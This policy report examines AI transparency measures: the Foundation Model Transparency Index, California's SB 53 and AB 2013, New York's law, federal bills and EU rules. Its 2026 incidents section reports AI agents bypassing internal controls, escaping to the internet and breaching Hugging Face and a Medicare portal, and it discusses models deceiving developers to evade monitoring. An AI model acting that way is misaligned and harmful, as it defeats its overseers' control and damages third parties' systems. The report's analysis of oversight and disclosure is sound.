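OpenAI answered by quoting its system card, which said it had used "diverse datasets, including" public information, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer no point. The word "including" leaves it unclear whether the list is complete, and public information could mean downloaded datasets, crawled web pages or both. But Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta the point, although its answer also described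 public data only as "publicly available", alongside licensed data and data from its own products. The scorers took Meta's phrase to cover both datasets and crawling, so an answer that scores 1 can differ only slightly from one that scores 0.

Another indicator asks how much computing power the final training run used. The developer must give the number of operations to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured them. IBM multiplied the speed of its chips by the hours they ran:

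6.8 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour × 832,102 chip-hours ≈ 5.66 × 10^23 operations

IBM earned the point by publishing the number of operations its model used. Kaplan's later statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations would not earn it, because it gives only an upper limit. IBM's model used less than 1% of that limit, and IBM presumably gave away less by publishing its figure than the developer of a larger model would.

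A third indicator covers payment for licensed data. IBM said it paid a licence fee to three suppliers and that its contract with a fourth, Webhose, prohibited disclosure. IBM still won the point, because a contractual ban counts as an answer under the rules. It won five more points by stating that it used no customer data and commissioned no new data from people.

Such answers are informative if true, but the scorers judge whether an answer meets the definition and do not audit the company. IBM listed Scale, apparently the data company Scale AI, as a supplier of licensed data. The notes for another indicator list Scale AI as a possible source of newly commissioned human data. IBM may well have bought existing data, but its answer is the only evidence a reader has.

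### Scores in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Most of the best-known developers scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

| Subject | Average share of points won |
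|---|---|
| Size, content and availability of training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Which products and customers depend on the model | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers who build on the model | 75% |

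Companies were most open about the rules and guidance they give customers, such as terms of use, which can also help the companies in court. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published tests of risks when they released the model. Ten disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. Only IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) said what their models had cost to build.

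No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had been trained on the answers.

Wan and colleagues attribute some of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits and competition. Google told them that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. But they argue that companies have a choice, since IBM scored every point for what goes into a model while Midjourney and Mistral scored none. This comparison probably understates the commercial pressure, because the developers whose models outside estimates suggest used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

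### How much did transparency fall?

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. The average score had fallen by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from scoring different companies.

The researchers also made some questions stricter and others easier. Previously, a developer could win a point with a very broad description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. On the easier questions, for example, a developer now has to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. A developer that lacks a figure can also now win the point by naming the supplier that has it.

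All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The models assessed also changed between the two years. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and its model assessed in 2025 was closed, whereas anyone could download the one assessed in 2024.

Individual companies' answers are better evidence of growing secrecy than the industry's average score, whose 17-point drop exaggerates the change. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. However, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16 under the same new questions.

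Another edition with the same indicators would allow a fairer comparison, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Objections to the score

Every indicator counts equally, so publishing terms of use is worth as much as publishing a risk evaluation. The index also implicitly gives more weight to subjects with more indicators. Twelve concern how the developer acquired its data, and only five concern risks. This affects the ranking. Writer's total is far higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but on the ten indicators about risks and the measures built into the model to reduce them, Writer scored four points and the other two scored seven each. The best defence of equal weighting is that any other weights would also be disputable, and that readers can apply their own because the researchers publish every answer, though few people who see a ranking will recalculate it.

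A company can also earn points by disclosing bad practice. One that reports paying its data workers very little earns the same point as one that reports paying them well, and a developer can earn it even by saying that it does not know how they are treated. This is defensible for a measure of disclosure. Food law also allows a very salty soup with an accurate label, and shoppers can use the label to avoid it. But people may mistake openness for good conduct. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* invites that mistake by opening with the company's score of 95.

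The index's treatment of open models, which anyone can download, drew criticism early on. EleutherAI, a research group that builds such models, objected in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that many indicators suit companies selling a finished service. The developer of an open model often cannot know who uses it, and releasing the model earns just one point, even though outsiders can then examine it directly.

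The 2025 rule for developers who lack information partly addresses this objection. Developers of open models averaged 50 points that year, compared with 35 for the others. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30, and these low scores seem fair, because a downloaded model does not reveal what data its developer used. A remaining problem is that the 2025 edition leaves out universities and non-profits, some of which publish their training data with their models.

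Companies may also score higher on the index just for writing their own reports. Those that did averaged 54 points in 2025, about twice as many as those that did not. These companies may simply be more open, so Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. The companies that wrote reports scored an average of 4.6 out of six on these indicators, and the others scored 3.5. The smaller gap suggests that much of the difference in total scores came from writing a report. Still, the reports can make new information public. In 2024 companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, which is the best evidence that the index changes behaviour.

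The Stanford institutions behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, which is a possible conflict of interest. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the scores, and readers can check the published reasons for each of IBM's 95 points.

### A proposal for standard reports

Several members of the same group wanted companies to publish this information regularly, whether or not anyone was scoring them. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani et al.) bases its proposal mainly on the reports of social media companies and also draws on financial reporting and drug safety. It sets out six design principles, each with a counterpart in an older disclosure regime.

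| Principle | What it requires | A counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Put all the information in one place | The SEC's EDGAR database |
| Structure | Answer specific questions under clear headings | The set contents of a drug company's 15-day alert |
| Context | Explain the facts so that readers can interpret them | Management's discussion of results in an annual report |
| Independent specification | Let someone other than the company decide what it must report | The European Commission's template for platforms |
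| Standardisation | Have every company report the same things in the same form | Accounting principles |
| Methods | State how the company calculated each figure | Published laboratory methods for testing food |

Social media companies had followed the first three principles reasonably well and the others badly. Facebook, for example, published an incomplete count of complaints in Germany. Bommasani and colleagues wanted AI companies to adopt better habits while the industry was young, before a scandal forced them to.

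"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" uses the index's 100 indicators as a draft of what AI transparency reports should contain, and compares them with six government policies, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The overlap was partial, so a company could satisfy a policy without disclosing the information that many of the indicators cover. Where the requirements overlapped, a single report could serve several governments and reduce the cost of compliance.

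The index's 2024 edition had companies write the transparency reports themselves. Governments have meanwhile supported a looser format through the G7's Hiroshima process, which invites developers to answer a common questionnaire. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers a question about how it defines and classifies risks by describing its own safety framework. A common questionnaire makes such answers easier to find, but open questions like this one let each company decide how precise to be.

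### Influence without legal power

The researchers cannot fine a company or demand its records, so they rely on its concern for its reputation. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani hoped that companies would be motivated to improve by seeing how they compared with competitors. Every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 raised its score. But the share of companies that agreed to submit reports then fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, reasons that would not excuse a drug company from reporting a death.

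Reputational pressure seems to work best on companies that want to advertise their openness, as IBM does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, ranked together in the middle of the 2025 index, with only DeepSeek among them. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

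Business customers may put more pressure on AI companies to disclose information than the public does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and security risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. However, four companies are weak evidence, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company declined to take part because it thought such transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

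Buyers could make the index more powerful by writing particular indicators into their contracts. A hospital, for example, might require a clear policy on deleting patients' data and ignore the developer's water use. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) similarly recommends starting with whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it could inform, whereas the index gives everyone the same 100 answers.

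Legislators can draft disclosure rules from the indicators, whose definitions are often precise enough to put into a regulation. One indicator, for instance, requires a developer to list every language that makes up at least 1% of its text data, with percentages to two significant figures. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition influenced the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. They are describing the effect of their own work, but the connection is plausible, and Bommasani later helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

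A legislature would still have to decide which of the 100 facts companies should be required to disclose. The case for requiring disclosure is stronger for risk evaluations than for a company's organisation chart, which also earns a point in the index. The legislature would then need to set a fixed deadline, give inspectors access to company records, and penalise missing or false answers, none of which the researchers can do.

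Outside scoring can continue under such a law and may become easier. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* page grades Meta's public summary of one model's training data against an official template. The summary received 53.61%, a C, for transparency, and lost points because Meta put some key information on other web pages.

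## American state laws on frontier AI developers

California was the first American state to set deadlines and penalties for safety reports by the largest AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, and legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The law they passed mainly requires disclosure. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all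 of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

### Whom the law binds

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

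Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
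- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, one at a time, or a model that repeated information already available elsewhere.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the level of ability at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

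California's law lets each company set its own danger levels and choose its own safeguards, then requires the company to follow them. This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously abandon freely, but it also rewards vague wording. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing than a promise to commission it before every release.

Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they release it.

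| Every frontier developer states | A large frontier developer also summarises |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| The release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and types of output the model supports | How far outside evaluators took part |
| The intended uses and any general restrictions | Other steps it took under its framework |

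The company can include all of this in its system card. The left-hand column requires little more than a product page would contain, and much less than the model card Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, which included error rates and training data. The right-hand column is more useful because it covers test results, but the developer still chooses the tests.

A developer may remove trade secrets from the published documents, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

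The framework must also explain how the company decides whether a modification is large enough to require a new report. This matters for models such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without its own system card after SB 53 took effect. If Pro was only a different setting of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI could argue that one report covered both.

### What only the state sees

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, and some models are never released. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

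A frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. There are four kinds.

| What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
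| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A drug company must send a follow-up report if it learns more about a patient's reaction, but follow-up reports are optional for AI developers.

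The conditions in the right-hand column make the reporting duty much narrower than the name "critical safety incident" suggests. If spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful at that point. The 24-hour deadline has the same weakness, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, a developer that lost control of a model and expected it to injure someone would not have to report this until the injury happened, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

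Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The FCC also keeps phone companies' outage reports confidential. From January 2027, the California office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

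### False statements, whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to materially mislead people about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike the FTC's rules on deception, SB 53 does not require a false statement to matter to consumers, so California could act on a false claim about how a company monitors its models.

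Employees may know whether such a claim is false, though outsiders rarely do. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop certain employees from reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Developers also may not punish those employees for reporting. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

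SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a concealed incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. The EU's Digital Services Act would allow a fine of up to $1.2 billion for a platform with $20 billion in revenue. SB 53 also sets no daily fine for a late report, unlike the American law on missing clinical trial results.

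SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If a well-funded start-up with little revenue trained a frontier model and concealed an incident, it would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states' laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

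The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

The main remaining differences make New York's law stricter than California's. New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days after discovery. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, whereas California gave the work to an emergency agency with many other responsibilities. New York's Act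 takes effect in 2027, according to a Fox News opinion article.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites laws in Illinois (S.B. 315), California and New York, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

### The threshold and the Claude models

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations. SB 53's main reporting duties do not apply to those models, which is a serious problem for the law.

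A different way of counting operations does not seem to explain the result. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. If reinforcement learning takes only 2 × 10^25, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the law does not apply unless a later update adds another 2 × 10^25. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes training after pretraining. The post quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

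SB 53 does not mention operations used to generate training data, or to train a large model whose answers are then used to train a smaller one, so it is unclear whether they count toward a model's total. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model it keeps private, and 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on that model's answers. The smaller model may be nearly as capable, but if only its own training counts, it reaches a fifth of the threshold.

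Under California's law, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply to each model separately. It does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving one. The developer may publish a system card for such a model anyway, but California could not fine it for stopping. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect a frontier developer's employees who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models.

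Outsiders also cannot tell which models are above the threshold. Kaplan did not name them, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish or file the number of operations. One commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceed the threshold, while several earlier Opus models do not. An auditor could calculate the number, as IBM did for the transparency index, but would need the company's records.

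The alternatives have problems too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one basis for shared limits on development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises Kaplan's reply. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The tests did not all use the same settings, but the gaps suggest a limit on loss would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

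Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. Independent evaluators with access to the company would take part. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry legislators, but a developer can't know a model's test scores before training it, and the scores depend on how the tester sets up the test. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models.

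California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. But the department accepted public comments only until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement.

California's attorney general cannot change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier draft of the bill granted that power, but legislators removed it, according to the California Assembly. The FDA, by contrast, can add a nutrient to food labels without a new statute. The simplest fix would be for the legislature to apply the reporting duties to every major model from a company that is already a large frontier developer.

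### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI said that rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Anthropic has reported that some Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes both cases.

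An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

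American law already required companies to disclose some incidents of this kind, but each duty has its own trigger.

| Duty | When it applies | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| SEC Form 8-K | A cybersecurity incident that a public company finds material | Investors |
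| State data breach laws | A breach exposes certain personal information | The people affected and, in some states, a regulator |

Reports of the Hugging Face break-in mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so deception is the only kind of incident in SB 53 that could plausibly fit. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if the agents ran on a frontier model and deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A program can bypass a control by exploiting a technical flaw without deceiving anyone, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Any report would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

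Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, and SB 53 exempts deception from reporting only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A test of hacking skills is not necessarily such an evaluation, so unexpected deception during one might still be reportable. But if the models attacked the wrong computers without deceiving Anthropic, the company did not have to report the incidents.

Even if SB 53 had applied in the Australian case, it would not have guaranteed a prompt warning. The 15-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach, and the report would have gone to California. The law lets officials forward reports to other parts of the American government but does not mention foreign governments. It also does not require the developer to notify the organisation whose system its model entered. Data breach laws usually place the main duty to report on the organisation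 that holds the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

OpenAI published its 19 cases voluntarily, under its own framework. They gave the public information that SB 53 would not have provided, even if every case had met the law's conditions. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when. It began publishing them in September, so the public waited at least two months to learn of those from May and June. Readers also cannot tell how many similar cases OpenAI left out. Researchers exposed gaps in social networks' reports by comparing them with the EU's database of moderation decisions, but no such second source exists for AI incidents.

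Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public, unless the behaviour exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. Enough cases became known anyway to prompt a political response. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, CalMatters).

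The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state set minimum safety standards, whereas SB 53 leaves each company to write its own. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes two recently signed laws that could supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

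The recommendations would restore outside checks of the kind that legislators dropped from SB 53 in 2025, but most would need new legislation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen other writers (2026), is more favourable to the existing law. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but agrees that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California emergency office that receives the reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

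### Alleged violations

The clearest public allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

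OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and would benefit from a lenient reading of it. A food company cannot defend a wrong sodium figure with a lenient reading of its own wording, because officials wrote the definition. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project cannot take the dispute to court. Shareholders, by contrast, can sue over a misleading company filing without waiting for the SEC.

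A late system card can also raise questions under SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries no later than a model's release. The card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after reports of the model's launch in July 2026. This does not prove a violation, because the company may have published the required facts elsewhere, the card may be a revised version, or the model may have been trained with too little computing power for the law to apply.

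As of early December 2026, California's attorney general appears to have filed no public lawsuit under SB 53 over any of these events. In the law's first year, that is not strong evidence of leniency, but the FDA's experience with clinical trials suggests that companies will notice if the lack of lawsuits continues.

### The law on training data

Another California law, AB 2013, covers many more developers than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. Since January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post documentation about the data used to train it. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and to substantial modifications of them. It exempts a few kinds of systems, such as those used to fly aircraft and certain military systems.

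The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve points. For example, developers must identify the sources or owners of the data and state whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. They must also give at least a general range for the number of data points.

Companies got some of their worst scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for disclosing these facts. AB 2013 could therefore fill a large gap, but it does not specify how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. It also creates no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

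xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, days before it took effect. The company argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that making it publish the secret amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague and compels speech.

Courts have taken the property argument seriously in other industries. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets in data that a pesticide maker gives to a regulator. But a company's claim is much weaker if it submits the data knowing the government may disclose it. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, because the companies would have lost valuable recipes.

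AB 2013 requires developers to disclose much less than the recipe for a model. A developer could name a news archive it licensed without revealing how it filtered the articles or how much weight it gave them. xAI's objection is strongest for models trained before the law passed in 2024, because their developers could not have known they would have to describe the data. The vague term "high-level" also weakens the property argument, since a company that can comply with a general description does not have to reveal much that is secret.

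In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms. California has a stronger defense against the speech claim than it had for its law on social media reports, because the origin and size of a dataset are mostly matters of fact.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. On 24 September 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and the Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a bill to make certain AI companies disclose more, with the FTC enforcing it (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC has long experience with false claims, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. The strength of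 any such law would therefore depend partly on whether Congress let the agency seek a penalty for a first violation.

One proposed bill would require companies to report warning signs, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover some events that SB 53 leaves out because nobody has been hurt. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable care to prevent harm.

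President Trump's administration has concentrated on stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to override them. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

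Despite the threat, state legislators were passing more AI laws than before, the Associated Press reported in June, though with narrower aims, such as regulating how chatbots interact with children or how employers use AI (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

Supporters of a single national law argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute of a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell. That argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for frontier safety reports. California and New York use such similar definitions that a developer can write one framework for both, and sending New York an incident report within 72 hours adds little cost for a company with more than $500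 million in revenue.

A better argument for a federal law is that the dangers cross state borders. An AI agent that leaves a server in California may enter a computer in Texas or Australia, and a federal agency could warn the victims more easily than a state emergency office. A federal law would also bind a developer that did no business in California or New York. But if Congress overrode the state laws before setting up its own reporting system, developers would again decide whether to report even a fatal incident, unless another law applied.

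SB 53 already allows for a gentler transition to federal rules by letting California's emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule also meets California's reporting duty, but the state can still penalise a large developer that breaks the federal rule. Congress could take the same approach by setting a national minimum and letting states demand more.

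The November 2026 elections made a federal law more likely but not certain. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to seek strict rules but notes that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. A disclosure law is a natural compromise because it is less restrictive than licensing or a ban and already has sponsors in both parties.

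## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act covers many models that are too small for California's frontier law. It also requires more information, but most of this goes to business customers or to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used them to ask questions.

### Who receives what

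*Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, normally requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to prepare three documents.

| Document | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the company trained and tested the model, test results, computing power, energy use |
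| Information for customers (Annex XII) | Companies that build the model into their own products | Intended tasks, rules on use, technical requirements, type and origin of the training data |
| Summary of training content | The public | Data sources, on an official template |

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the technical documentation includes facts that developers rarely publish, such as the number of operations used in training. Officials must keep the documentation confidential. The Commission may prescribe how companies measure computing power and energy so that their figures are comparable, much as published laboratory methods make food labels comparable.

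Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its customers on another company's model. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the model's developer must tell the bank how many parameters (roughly, weights) the model has and how long an input it accepts. The information must give the bank a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, though the annex does not list test results. A bank that does not get this information can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel for companies that build on a model.

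Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the first two documents, unless the model is among the most advanced. They must still publish the training summary, and every developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the form that developers fill in.

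| Part of the template | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| General information | The model and its versions, the kinds of data (such as text or images) and their approximate size |
| Data sources | Public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, data from users, and data generated by AI |
| Data processing | How the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

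Developers that scrape data must name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of data collected, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. A developer that scraped a million websites would list 100,000 of them, and the owner of a small site outside that group could not tell whether the developer had used it.

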